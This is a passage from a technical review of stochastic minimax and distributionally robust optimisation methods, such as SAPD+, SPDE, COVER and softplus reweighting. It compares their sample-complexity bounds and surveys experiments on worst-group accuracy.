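With η_x = ητ²/(8G²), the error in the model's direction is eventually at most a seventh of ‖∇Φ_τ‖, the same fraction as for projected ascent. Neither the step size nor this bound depends explicitly on the number of losses. With exact losses the best choice is ητ = 1, which makes the model's step size τ/(8G²), proportional to the inverse of Φ_τ's curvature, G²/τ.

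With sampled losses, a small ητ averages the noise over about 2/(ητ) samples. The loss estimates must be accurate to about ετ/G, so ητ must be of order (ετ/(Gσ))², where σ² is now the variance of one sampled loss. The run then takes on the order of G⁴σ²Δ/(τ³ε⁴) steps, up to a factor of log n, with one sample of each loss per step. This sketch leaves out the noise in the model's steps, but it gives the same cubic dependence on 1/μ that Lin and colleagues prove for projected ascent.

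Published theorems on mirror ascent are less complete than those on projected ascent. Mirror ascent is a standard method for convex losses. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2024) cites a 2009 application by Nemirovski and co-workers to simplices with several million dimensions, where handling the constraint added almost no computation. For nonconvex losses and a strongly concave inner problem, Huang, Wu and Huang analysed a stochastic mirror descent ascent method with variance reduction. Zhang and colleagues found an error in its complexity proof and corrected the bound to κ⁵μ⁻¹ε⁻³. With κ = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the corrected bound is 10¹², compared with about 3 × 10⁷ for the best method with variance reduction.

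A nested-loop method by Rafique and co-workers comes closer to covering KL reweighting. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has complexity ε⁻⁴ up to a logarithmic factor when the objective is linear in y apart from a strongly convex penalty, as in KL reweighting. However, Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as limited to unconstrained y, which would exclude the simplex.

### How to sample the groups

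The two gradients need different sampling schemes. For the x-gradient, drawing group i with probability q_i keeps the estimate's mean square at or below G², as before. One can also draw a group uniformly and return n q_i ∇ℓ_i(x), but the mean square can then reach G² · nΣq_i². The factor nΣq_i² is 1 for equal weights and n when one group has all the weight, so uniform sampling gets noisier as the weight concentrates on fewer groups.

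Sampling from q is worse than uniform sampling for estimating the list of losses. An unbiased estimate must have ℓ_i/q_i in position i when group i is drawn, so its mean square is Σ ℓ_i²/q_i. In the three-loss example this is about 142, compared with about 5 for uniform sampling. Nearly all of the 142 comes from the third loss, which has the smallest weight and is drawn about once in 3,400 draws. If that group suddenly gets worse, the opponent's weights respond late. When the group is drawn, the multiplicative update with η = 0.1 multiplies its weight by about e⁶⁸ before normalisation, which gives it nearly all the weight.

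So it makes sense to sample groups from q for the model's gradient and to estimate the losses separately. When there are few groups, one can sample all of them at every step. For example, if ten groups all have losses of about 1 and single samples have a standard deviation of 0.5, drawing ten groups uniformly at random gives the loss vector a variance of 11.5, while one draw from each group gives 2.5. Subtracting a common baseline from the losses, such as their recent average, removes most of this difference. It does not change the average update, because the weights depend only on differences between losses.

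Extra samples should usually go to the losses. In the SAPD+ bound of Zhang and colleagues, the noise terms are of order

(LΔ/ε⁴)(σ_x² + κσ_q²),

where σ_x² and σ_q² are the variances of the two gradients, and a measure of the starting gap takes the place of Δ. Noise in the q-gradient costs κ times as much as noise in the x-gradient. Loss values are also cheaper to compute than loss gradients, since they need no backward pass through the model.

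### SAPD+: a sequence of easier problems

Two-timescale descent ascent pays for its κ³ because the best reply keeps moving while the opponent chases it. SAPD+ holds the problem still for a while. Given a centre x_t, it approximately solves

min over x, max over y, of f(x,y) + L‖x − x_t‖²,

whose solution in x is the point x̂ of the Moreau envelope. This problem is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, so both players can take steps that reflect their own noise and curvature, without the gap of order κ² between them.

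The inner solver predicts the next gradient in y by adding the gradient's change since the previous step to its current value. It then takes an ascent step on y using the predicted gradient, and a descent step on x using the new y. After a set number of rounds, the averages of the inner iterates become the next centre and the next starting weights.

Solving each inner problem to an accuracy of about ε²/L in value takes on the order of κσ²/ε² samples. About LΔ/ε² centres are enough, as in any proximal-point method, so the total is on the order of κLΔσ²/ε⁴ samples. The lower bound that Zhang and colleagues cite grows only as κ^(1/3), so it matches this rate in ε but not in κ. Zhou's 2026 lower bound matches it in both. For merely concave problems, Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty with a coefficient of order ε²/(LD²) and obtain a rate of ε⁻⁶. The guarantee is that the expected envelope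 gradient is at most ε at one of the centres, but it doesn't identify which one. An extra selection procedure finds a suitable centre but adds a logarithmic factor.

SAPD+ can also handle the KL penalty as written, because its objective may include a separate convex term g(y) that need not be smooth. The solver never differentiates g. It takes each ascent step by maximising the linear part of the objective minus g and a squared distance. The theorem wants the strong concavity in the smooth part, which one can arrange by moving a quadratic across:

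smooth part: Σ q_i ℓ_i(x) − τ‖q‖², and g(q) = τ·KL(q‖uniform) − τ‖q‖².

On the simplex g is convex, because the KL penalty has curvature of at least 2τ in every direction that keeps the sum of the weights fixed. The ascent step then needs a small numerical search but no samples. Zhang and colleagues require bounded domains unless g has bounded subgradients, and those of the KL penalty are unbounded near the boundary of the simplex. Their theorem therefore covers KL reweighting when x is confined to a bounded set.

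### SPDE: the same rates in one loop

*Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods* removes the inner loop by moving the centre a little at every iteration. Besides x and y, SPDE keeps a centre z and a momentum vector v for the opponent. Each iteration uses three fresh batches:

1. **Predictor.** From the gradients at (x,y), take a trial step to (x̃,ỹ). The model's gradient includes the pull 2L(x − z) towards the centre, and the opponent's includes v.
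2. **Corrector.** Recompute the gradients at (x̃,ỹ) and use them to take the real step from (x,y).
3. **Damped momentum.** Shrink v slightly and add a multiple of the opponent's gradient at the new point. When the simplex cuts a step short, SPDE records the missing part and subtracts it here, so that momentum does not build up against the boundary.
4. **Moving centre.** Replace z by z + β(x − z).

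The momentum lets the centre move at a rate β of order 1/√κ. The method takes on the order of 1/(βε²) iterations with σ²/(βε²) samples each, for a total of order κε⁻⁴ samples. For merely concave problems, SPDE subtracts a penalty (τ/2)‖y‖², which on the simplex is the same as penalising the distance from equal weights. For game stationarity, τ can be of order ε, so β is of order √ε and the total is of order ε⁻⁵. For optimisation stationarity, τ must be of order ε², so β is of order ε and the total is of order ε⁻⁶.

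SPDE returns the pair (x,y) from a random iteration if the target is game stationarity. If the target is optimisation stationarity, it instead returns the centre z from a random iteration, although the gradients update x.

VR-SPDE replaces the fresh batches with a variance-reduced estimate, which it recomputes from a large batch about every 1/ε queries. Its ordinary batches are of order 1/(β²ε) instead of 1/(βε²), so they are smaller only when β is larger than ε. In the merely concave case with optimisation stationarity, β is of order ε, so the two batch sizes are of the same order.

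The table compares these methods with SREDA, an earlier variance-reduced method that runs several ascent steps per model step. The "Samples per step" column is for NC-SC problems and omits the occasional large batches that the last three methods use. Those three methods also need a mean-square smooth oracle. A dash means the papers compared here report no such guarantee.

| Method | Loops | Samples per step | NC-SC | NC-C, optimisation | NC-C, game |
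|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale descent ascent | 1 | κε⁻² | κ³ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁸ | – |
| SAPD+ | 2 | 1 | κε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | – |
| SPDE | 1 | √κ ε⁻² | κε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁵ |
| SREDA | 2 | κε⁻¹ | κ³ε⁻³ | – | – |
| SAPD+ with variance reduction | 2 | κε⁻¹ | κ²ε⁻³ | – | – |
| VR-SPDE | 1 | κε⁻¹ | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁶ | ε^(−9/2) |

SPDE requires the objective to be smooth on a neighbourhood of the whole simplex, so it cannot be applied directly to an objective with the KL penalty. The plain reweighted loss meets this requirement, and because SPDE has its own penalty, minimising the largest loss does not require the KL term.

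The constants omitted from the table are very large. With all other quantities set to 1, the parameters in the theorems for optimisation stationarity give about 10⁸ · κε⁻⁴ samples for SAPD+ and 7 × 10¹⁶ · κε⁻⁴ for SPDE. The step and batch sizes for two-timescale descent ascent suggest a constant of only a few thousand in front of κ³ε⁻⁴. By these bounds, two-timescale descent ascent, the simplest method, would need fewer samples than SAPD+ until κ reaches roughly 200, and fewer than SPDE until κ is far larger. These constants reflect convenient steps in the proofs more than the behaviour of the algorithms, and users tune the parameters in practice. In the two-group experiment of the SPDE paper, β is 0.5, whereas the theorem's formula for the same penalty gives about 4 × 10⁻⁷ when L = 1.

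## What if the weights are eliminated and the log-sum-exp is optimised directly?

With ten groups, the weights take almost no memory to store. Keeping one weight per training example is harder, and *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons. Updating all n weights at every step takes time proportional to n, sampling examples in proportion to their weights takes more work than sampling uniformly, and n is unknown in advance if the data arrive as a stream. Memory alone is a minor problem, since a million weights take up 4 megabytes.

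The KL penalty makes the stored weights unnecessary, because the closed form Φ_τ depends only on x. One can try to minimise Φ_τ like any other training loss, but this is difficult because its logarithm is outside the average over examples.

### A minibatch gives a biased gradient

Let S(x) be the average of exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ) over all n examples, so that Φ_τ = τ log S. Its gradient is a ratio of two averages:

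∇Φ_τ(x) = [average of exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ) ∇ℓ_i(x)] / S(x).

The same ratio appears in *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026), on controlling physical systems with random inputs, where Φ_τ is called the entropic risk. A random batch of m examples gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but the ratio of the two estimates is biased.

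The bias is worst at m = 1. The numerator exp(ℓ_i/τ)∇ℓ_i is then divided by exp(ℓ_i/τ), so the example has softmax weight 1 whatever its loss or the temperature. The program minimises the average loss without raising an error. The same thing happens if several devices hold one example each and normalise their weights separately.

For larger batches, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the method minimises a surrogate, the expected value of τ log(average of exp(ℓ_i/τ) over the batch). The batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of this surrogate's gradient. The surrogate never exceeds Φ_τ, because the logarithm is concave. For the losses 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 0.1, sampled with replacement, it is 0.667 for batch size m = 1, 0.801 for m = 2 and 0.894 for m = 10, while Φ_τ is 0.903. Reducing the batch size therefore moves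 the objective towards the average loss, as raising the temperature does.

Expanding the logarithm to second order gives the size of the gap:

Φ_τ − surrogate ≈ τ(nΣq_i² − 1)/(2m),

where the q_i are the softmax weights over the full data. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) derives a term of the same form, the variance of the exponentials over twice their squared mean, for classifiers that sample their classes. The gradient's bias also falls as 1/m, because it comes from the product of two errors, one in the numerator and one in the denominator, that are each of order 1/√m.

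Both statements hold only when m is well above nΣq_i², which equals n when one example has all the weight. If one example in 1,000 has loss 1, the rest have loss 0, and τ = 0.1, the example with loss 1 should get 96 per cent of the weight. A batch of 32 contains it about 3 per cent of the time, so its average weight across batches is only about 3 per cent. The surrogate is 0.02, while Φ_τ is 0.31.

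Levy and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/m that doesn't depend on τ, provided that the losses have no such gap in their upper tail, meaning that the inverse of their cumulative distribution function is Lipschitz. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the largest of m random draws is on average 1/(m+1) below the maximum, so even the worst loss is easy to estimate. Without this assumption, they prove only a bound of order 1/√m for a related objective, the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, and that rate cannot be improved in general. The assumption is doubtful when the data contain a rare group or a few mislabelled examples.

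For convex losses with a Lipschitz inverse distribution function, about 1/ε² steps with a batch size of order 1/ε bring the expected objective value within ε of the minimum, using about 1/ε³ gradients in total. The result covers every objective in the family, including the KL penalty, but does not apply to neural networks.

### Can a better estimator remove the bias?

No estimator that always uses only part of the data can be an unbiased estimator of log-sum-exp. Lin, Liu and Lin (2025) prove this in *Sampled Estimators for SoftMax Must Be Biased* for classifiers that sample a subset of the classes, and the same reasoning applies here. The expected value of such an estimator is a sum of functions that each ignore some of the losses, and log-sum-exp cannot be written that way.

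Levy and colleagues get closer by using a random batch size. Their multilevel estimator starts from the softmax gradient of a small batch of n₀ examples and adds a correction. To compute the correction, it draws a level J, where each level is half as likely as the one before, up to a limit. It then computes the softmax gradient of 2^J·n₀ examples, subtracts the average of the gradients of the two half-batches, and divides the difference by the probability of J. On average, the estimate equals the softmax gradient for the largest batch allowed. With n₀ = 1 and a largest batch of 1,024, each step uses 11 examples on average instead of 1,024.

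The bias is then the same as for the large batch, but the noise is greater because the rare large batches have large multipliers. The variance bounds of Levy and colleagues cover the KL penalty when the weights are also capped. In their experiments, an ordinary minibatch of well-chosen size worked better than this estimator.

### Keeping a running estimate of the average exponential

The other remedy treats Φ_τ as a composition: an outer function, τ log, of an inner average S(x). Random examples give unbiased estimates of S and of ∇S, and only the division by S causes trouble. So the algorithm remembers S from one step to the next:

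- Keep a single number u, and after each draw replace it by (1 − a)u + a·exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ) for a small a.
- Move x along −exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ)∇ℓ_i(x)/u, where u comes from the earlier draws.

The example's multiplier is now exp(ℓ_i/τ)/u, which is close to nq_i and requires storing only u instead of n weights. For the three losses above, it is about 2.64, 0.36 and 0.0009, even when the batch is a single example.

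An error in u changes the length of the average step but not its direction. Fixing u at 1 would amount to minimising S itself, which has the same stationary points as Φ_τ because the logarithm is increasing. But ∇S is S/τ times ∇Φ_τ, and S can vary by a factor of exp(loss range/τ) during training, so no single step size would suit the whole run without dividing by u to correct for this variation.

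Individual steps are still noisy, and the method of Qi and colleagues, called COVER, reduces the noise with a second running estimate, v, of ∇S:

```
repeat T times:
    x_new ← x − η τ v/u
    draw one example i
    u ← exp(ℓ_i(x_new)/τ) + (1 − a)(u − exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ))
    v ← ∇exp(ℓ_i(x_new)/τ) + (1 − a)(v − ∇exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ))
    x ← x_new
return x from a random step
```

With a = 1, the old estimates drop out, so τv/u equals ∇ℓ_i and the program minimises the average loss again. When a is small, the last two updates apply the usual variance-reduction correction to u and v. This requires two backward passes per step and storing a vector v as large as the model.

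The correction improves the convergence rate. Near a point where the gradient has size ε, one step moves x by about ηε. A plain running average has noise of order √a and lags by about 1/a steps, which adds an error of order ηε/a. Keeping both errors below ε requires a and η of order ε², so the run takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps. The correction removes the lag and leaves only the sampling noise in each change. These errors are independent, so they add up to ηε/√a instead of ηε/a. With the same a, η can then be of order ε, and the run takes on the order of ε⁻³ steps.

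Qi and colleagues prove this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for reaching ‖∇Φ_τ(x)‖ ≤ ε with one example per step. They state it as ε^(−3/2) because their ε bounds the squared norm. The rate matches the lower bound for ordinary nonconvex minimisation with a mean-square smooth oracle, so at a fixed temperature, KL reweighting requires no higher power of 1/ε than average-case training.

The theorem assumes that the losses lie between 0 and some ℓ_max and are Lipschitz and smooth. It also needs the outer function τ log to be Lipschitz and smooth, which fails near zero, so Qi and colleagues shift the losses down by ℓ_max to keep S at least exp(−ℓ_max/τ). The estimate u can still become negative. Suppose τ = 0.1, u equals S, and the algorithm draws an example whose exponential was 10S before its loss fell by 0.025. The exponential is now 7.8S, and for small a the new u is about 7.8S − 9S = −1.2S.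 The next step would then go uphill. A program should keep u above a positive floor, which the published algorithm does not do.

### RECOVER and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

COVER's step size shrinks gradually with the step count, but practitioners usually prefer to cut it by a constant factor periodically. RECOVER, also from Qi and colleagues, runs COVER in stages, each with a fixed step size. It passes x, u and v to the next stage, which avoids the large batch that other variance-reduced methods use at a restart.

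Its guarantee is of a different kind. After on the order of 1/(με) examples, for ε ≤ μ, the expected value of Φ_τ is within ε of its global minimum. This requires

‖∇Φ_τ(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(Φ_τ(x) − min Φ_τ),

a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality on the model's side, whereas the earlier one concerned the opponent's. Under it every stationary point is a global minimum, so it assumes away the main difficulty of nonconvex training.

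Qi and colleagues show that the inequality holds if every weighted loss Σ q_i ℓ_i satisfies it with the same μ, giving the squared error of a linear model as an example. This condition fails for the losses (x₁ − 1)² and (x₂ − 1)². With weights 1 − δ and δ, the largest valid μ is 2δ, which tends to zero with δ, so no positive μ works for every weight vector. Their result for neural networks therefore assumes a positive lower limit on the softmax weights, and it holds only close to a random initialisation. COVER's rate is safer to rely on for a network in ordinary training.

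### Letting the temperature adjust itself

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, limit the opponent by a constraint, KL(q‖uniform) ≤ r, and keep only a small penalty λ₀·KL(q‖uniform). By duality the temperature becomes a variable λ that the algorithm minimises together with x:

min over x and λ ≥ λ₀ of λ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i(x)/λ)) + (λ − λ₀)r.

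Instead of choosing a temperature, the user chooses r, a limit on how far the weights may diverge from uniform. For the losses 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the weights at temperature 0.1 have a divergence of 0.73 from uniform, so r = 0.73 gives λ = 0.1. If all the gaps between the losses halve, λ halves too and the weights stay the same, until λ reaches λ₀. With a fixed temperature, the weights would move towards uniform as the gaps shrank.

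Here u affects the direction of the step as well as its length, because the derivative in λ contains log S. The simpler algorithm, SCDRO, uses plain running averages and needs ε⁻⁴ examples. ASCDRO adds the variance-reduction correction and needs ε⁻³, up to a logarithm. Both use one example per step, and the work per step doesn't grow with n. They look for a point that is nearly stationary in x and λ together, subject to the constraints on both. The assumptions are that x has a bounded domain and that the losses are bounded, Lipschitz and smooth. If no loss exceeds C in absolute value, the best λ is at most λ₀ + C/r, and the proof uses this upper limit to show that the objective is smooth.

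### Replacing the exponential by a softplus

Gladin and colleagues change the objective so that ordinary stochastic gradients become unbiased. The starting point is a way of writing log-sum-exp as a minimum over one extra number:

Φ_τ(x) = min over α of α − τ + τ · average of exp((ℓ_i(x) − α)/τ).

The minimum occurs at α = Φ_τ(x). For a fixed α this is a plain average over examples, so one example gives an unbiased gradient in x and α. However, if α is too low, the exponentials and the steps become enormous. Gladin and colleagues therefore replace exp(t) by the softplus (1/ρ)log(1 + ρ exp(t)), which is close to exp(t) while ρ exp(t) is small and grows only linearly after that. The gradient from example i is then w_i∇ℓ_i(x) in x and 1 − w_i in α, with

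w_i = 1/(ρ + exp((α − ℓ_i(x))/τ)).

The multiplier w_i corresponds to nq_i and is at most 1/ρ, the cap that the modified KL penalty imposes on the weights. The updates raise α when the multipliers average more than 1 and lower it when they average less.

For small ρ, the new objective lies below Φ_τ by about τρ·nΣq_i²/2, so for concentrated weights the error is about that of a batch of 1/ρ examples. With ρ = 0.001, the algorithm has roughly the bias of a batch of 1,000 while processing one example at a time. Gladin and colleagues prove that the error is at most τρ·n·max q_i when the cap lies above the largest softmax weight, that is, when ρ < 1/(n·max q_i). They also state a simpler bound of ρ for the sum of exponentials instead of their average, at τ = 1, but the cap on nq_i is then n/ρ, which no weight can reach. When the cap binds, the objective changes substantially. As τ goes to zero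 at a fixed ρ, the objective tends to the average of the worst fraction ρ of the losses, not to the largest loss. For a million examples and ρ = 0.001, that is the average of the worst thousand.

Their convergence theorem assumes convex losses. For τ = 1, the expected error in value after N steps is of order 1/(ρ√N) + ρK, where K is the largest value of nΣq_i² over the domain. If ρ is chosen to balance the two terms, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of K²/ε⁴ steps.

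For nonconvex losses, Gladin and colleagues prove only that the softplus objective is smooth if the losses are smooth and bounded below. This is enough to apply the standard theory of stochastic gradient descent, at least for Lipschitz losses. For these losses, the curvature in (x, α) is at most L/ρ + (G² + 1)/(4ρτ) and the gradient noise is bounded, so for fixed ρ and τ the method reaches an ε-stationary point of the softplus objective in O(ε⁻⁴) steps.

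Two steps separate such a point from a stationary point of Φ_τ. If ρ·nΣq_i² ≤ 1/2, then at the best α the multipliers w_i differ from nq_i by at most 4ρ·nΣq_i² on average, so the gradients differ by at most 4Gρ·nΣq_i². A ρ of order ε is therefore enough, but the curvature and the noise then grow as ε shrinks, and the total exceeds ε⁻⁴. The second step is harder to control because a small derivative in α does not guarantee that α is near its best value. The objective can be almost flat in α when most multipliers are close to 0 or 1/ρ.

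The table compares the guarantees at a fixed temperature, ignoring constants and logarithms. Every method except the first can use one example per step.

| Method | Losses | Target | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over a batch of 1/ε | convex, no gap in the upper tail | value within ε | ε⁻³ |
| COVER | nonconvex, bounded | ‖∇Φ_τ‖ ≤ ε | ε⁻³ |
| RECOVER | Polyak–Łojasiewicz | value within ε | 1/(με) |
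| SCDRO | nonconvex, bounded | stationary in (x, λ) | ε⁻⁴ |
| ASCDRO | nonconvex, bounded | stationary in (x, λ) | ε⁻³ |
| Softplus, ρ of order ε | convex | value within ε | ε⁻⁴ |

### The price of a low temperature

The constants that the table leaves out can be far larger than the powers of ε. For losses between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the outer function in COVER's analysis has a curvature of up to τ·exp(2/τ), or about 5 × 10⁷, although the curvature of Φ_τ itself is at most 11 when L = G = 1. ASCDRO's proof bounds the variance of the sampled exponentials by exp(2C/λ₀), and its constants depend exponentially on the problem's parameters, as stated in a footnote to the paper. The more recent *LongTails* (2026) gives a bound for averages of several log-sum-exps with convex exponents, and its ε⁻² term still carries a factor e^Δ, where Δ is the range of the exponents, which in the present notation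 is the loss range divided by τ.

Part of this is unavoidable. Suppose that in a stream of data the loss is 1 with probability exp(−1/τ) and 0 otherwise. The examples with loss 1 then get about half the total weight. At τ = 0.05 they occur about once in 485 million draws, and an algorithm that samples at random cannot account for them until it draws one.

The bias and the noise depend on nΣq_i², which for a finite dataset is at most n as well as at most exp(loss range/τ). With a million examples and losses between 0 and 1, n becomes the smaller bound once τ falls below 0.07. The exponential constants in the theorems are then much too pessimistic, though a factor of n is still large. The bound of n matters if the target is the largest loss, because τ then has to shrink like ε².

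Eliminating the weights also removes a way to reduce gradient noise. An algorithm that stores the weight vector has a record of which examples were hard and can sample from it. The single number u holds no such record, so an algorithm that stores only u has to find the hard examples again by chance. Qi and colleagues object to the noise of stored-weight methods that sample uniformly, but COVER also samples uniformly. Its multiplier exp(ℓ_i/τ)/u is nearly nq_i, so its raw gradients are about as noisy.

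Capping the weights limits the gradient noise without storing any weights. For a KL penalty with each weight capped at 1/(αn), Levy and colleagues prove that the variance of the batch gradient is at most of order G²/(αm), however small τ is. The softplus cap has the same effect, but it ignores how bad the worst examples are.

Overflow is a separate problem and easier to fix. Gladin and colleagues calculate that with τ = 0.01, exp(ℓ/τ) overflows in single precision once a loss reaches 0.89. The usual remedy, subtracting the largest loss, works within a batch, but u mixes exponentials from many batches and needs the same shift for all of them. With a plain running average, the program can store log u and do the update in logarithms. COVER's corrected update can't be done that way, because it subtracts a term and the result may be negative. The softplus form avoids overflow without either method,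 because log(1 + exp(t)) can be computed as t when t is large.

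## What do experiments show, and what does a stationary point leave unproved?

The theorems bound gradients, but most published experiments report losses and accuracies. Of the six studies in the table, only Gao and Liu measure how close their runs come to a stationary point. The two oldest studies came out before most of the theory. *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) trains one image classifier on data from several sources. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues) trains image and text classifiers to do well on the group where they perform worst.

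| Study | Models | Varied | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | deep image and text classifiers | regularisation, length of training | accuracy per group |
| Qian and colleagues | deep image classifiers | strength of a quadratic penalty, noise in the images | loss and accuracy per source |
| Qi and colleagues | deep image classifiers | temperature, class imbalance | test accuracy |
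| Panaganti and colleagues | language models | model size, type of opponent | share of problems solved |
| Gladin and colleagues | linear model, small image classifier | temperature, batch size, cap on the weights | value of the regularised objective |
| Gao and Liu | linear classifiers | algorithm, batch size | gradient norm of the regularised worst case |

None of the experiments tests how the ratio of the two step sizes affects the result. Gao and Liu, for example, try six values for each step size and plot only the best combination.

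### When a network fits every training example

Sagawa and colleagues define groups by combining a label with a feature that usually accompanies it. In one task, the label is hair colour in celebrity photographs, and blond men are the rare group. With ordinary settings, the networks fitted nearly every training photograph, including those of blond men. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new photographs from the worst group.

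| Settings | Training on the average loss | Training on the worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 41 |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 38 | 87 |
| Early stopping | 25 | 88 |

Group weighting made no difference under the ordinary settings because every training loss, including the largest, was near zero. A point where every loss gradient vanishes is stationary for any choice of weights, so ordinary training already satisfies the stationarity guarantee for the worst-case problem. A parameter penalty or early stopping keeps the losses away from zero, and the weights then affect which groups the model fits well. Regularisation without group weighting hurt the worst group, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot. Similarly, in a text task, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66 to 78 per cent with group weighting but left it at 66 per cent without.

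The theory still applies with the parameter penalty, since adding a multiple of ‖x‖² to each loss keeps the losses smooth. It does not cover early stopping, which ends the run before the gradient is small, so the success of early stopping is not evidence for the stationarity theorems.

If every sample is fresh, ℓ_i is the expected loss of group i on new data, and the theorems could in principle guarantee a stationary point of the worst-case loss on new data. But the bounds require millions of fresh samples, while the rarest group in another of the image tasks, waterbirds photographed on land, has 56 training images. Training has to reuse these images many times, so the guarantee covers only the loss on those 56. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a term proportional to 1/√(group size) to each group's loss, to make the opponent put more weight on groups whose training loss is a poor guide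 to their loss on new data.

### A quadratic penalty over image sources

Qian and colleagues fine-tuned one network on photographs of 24 kinds of pet from two collections, ImageNet and the smaller VGG, using a quadratic penalty that keeps the opponent's weights on the two sources nearly equal. Compared with fixed equal weights, this raised test accuracy from 88.5 to 89.4 per cent on ImageNet, the harder source, and lowered it from 89.9 to 89.4 on VGG. Training accuracy on ImageNet rose about twice as much, from 95.6 to 97.4 per cent, so only part of the improvement carried over to new images. A test on handwritten digits and house numbers gave a similar trade-off, with accuracy rising 0.8 points on the house numbers and falling 0.6 on the digits.

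A weaker penalty let the opponent's weights move further from equal and brought the two training losses closer together, as the theory of the inner problem predicts. Updating the two weights took almost no time, and the run was about as fast as one with fixed weights.

### The KL penalty on imbalanced images

Qi and colleagues removed most of the images from half of the classes in three standard datasets, then compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the average loss with RECOVER, their method for the KL-regularised worst case. They tried temperatures from 1 to 100. RECOVER had higher test accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and imbalance, by 0.1 to 4.3 percentage points. In the twelfth, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR100, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

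These temperatures are high. With ten classes, a uniform guess has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3. An example with this loss gets ten times the weight of a perfectly classified one at τ = 1, but only 1.6 times the weight at τ = 5 and almost the same weight at τ = 100. The worst-case value error τ log n is also uninformative, because at τ = 5 it is about 51 for the 25,500 images left in the ten-class dataset at the strongest imbalance, far above any ordinary loss. The experiments therefore support moderate reweighting on imbalanced data, but provide little evidence about minimising the largest loss.

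The comparison also changes both the objective and the algorithm. Running RECOVER at a very high temperature would have separated their effects, because the objective is then the average loss. RECOVER also had a temperature to tune, while plain gradient descent did not. In a similarly designed fine-tuning experiment on two larger imbalanced datasets, the KL objective beat both the ordinary loss and the focal loss by about one point.

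In a separate speed test at τ = 5, Qi and colleagues compared RECOVER with five other methods for the same objective. On 265,213 photographs of plants and animals, it took days less computing time than methods that store one weight per image. On a dataset of 3,000 images, one of those methods was just as fast. The plots show test accuracy against time and against examples processed, so they do not test the ε⁻³ rate, which concerns the gradient.

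### Group weights in reinforcement learning

Panaganti and colleagues trained three language models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 mathematics problems sorted into ten difficulty bins. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems that the best checkpoint of each run answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Parameters | Uniform training | Adversarial weights | Adversarial number of attempts |
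|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In the last column, the opponent decides how many practice answers the model generates for each bin, with the average fixed at four, instead of changing the weights. The gains are about the same size, so it is hard to attribute them to the worst-case objective. The study lacks a comparison with a fixed, non-adversarial preference for problems of medium difficulty, which would help.

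Panaganti and colleagues' method behaves as if its objective included an entropy term, although none was added. They attribute this to the multiplicative update, but the running average also matters. A plain multiplicative update adds up all past losses, so after t steps of size η it acts like a KL penalty with temperature 1/(ηt), which vanishes as training continues. Their method instead exponentiates a running average that reduces the weight of past losses by 12 per cent at each step, which keeps the temperature fixed. The exponent is 0.65 times the average loss, so the temperature τ is about 1.5, and the gap between the regularised and the true worst case can reach τ log 10 ≈ 3.5.

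That is large for this loss. By the paper's formulas, the loss is zero before the first update on a batch, apart from a small term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The weights that Panaganti and colleagues observed also fit the earlier objection that this loss does not separate solved problems from unsolved ones. Late in training, the opponent gave more weight to the bins that the model solved in roughly 60 to 90 per cent of recent checks than to those it nearly always failed. Such problems may well be the most useful to practise, but they aren't the group with the lowest accuracy.

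One smaller test, on the MATH benchmark, did measure worst-group accuracy. For a single attempt, it was 33.9 per cent with uniform training, 37.7 per cent with adversarial weights on fixed groups, and 39.6 per cent with the running average. With the running average, the opponent also spread its weight over about 24 groups instead of 12. Panaganti and colleagues did not vary the temperature or report gradient norms. They also note that their convergence theorem assumes convex losses, which these models don't have.

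### Tests of the softplus and single-loop methods

Gladin and colleagues measured the objective itself in a linear regression on 20,640 house prices. They varied the temperature between 0.2 and 5, the batch size between 10 and 1,000, and the parameter ρ that caps the weights. With batches of 1,000, their softplus method and the softmax over a batch reached similar values of the regularised objective. With smaller batches the softplus method usually did better, as expected from the bias of small batches. The best ρ was 0.001, while 0.1 left a visible error and 0.00001 slowed the run. Because the problem is convex, a low objective value here also means that the model is close to the best possible one.

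The second test trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, a quarter of them with wrong labels, and let the opponent alter each image subject to a penalty. The baseline minimised the average exponential without the logarithm. At temperature 1, it diverged within the first epoch at a learning rate of 0.001 and needed 0.0001, while the softplus method ran at 0.01. At temperature 0.2, the final objective was about 1.8 for the baseline and 1.3 for softplus with ρ = 0.01. Softplus with ρ = 1 did much worse, with a final objective between 4.8 and 6.0.

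A lower objective is not obviously a better result in this test, because a mislabelled digit keeps a high loss until the network learns the wrong label. Part of any reduction may therefore come from memorising errors. In a further experiment with 85 per cent of the labels wrong, however, Gladin and colleagues report that lower objective values can go with better predictions.

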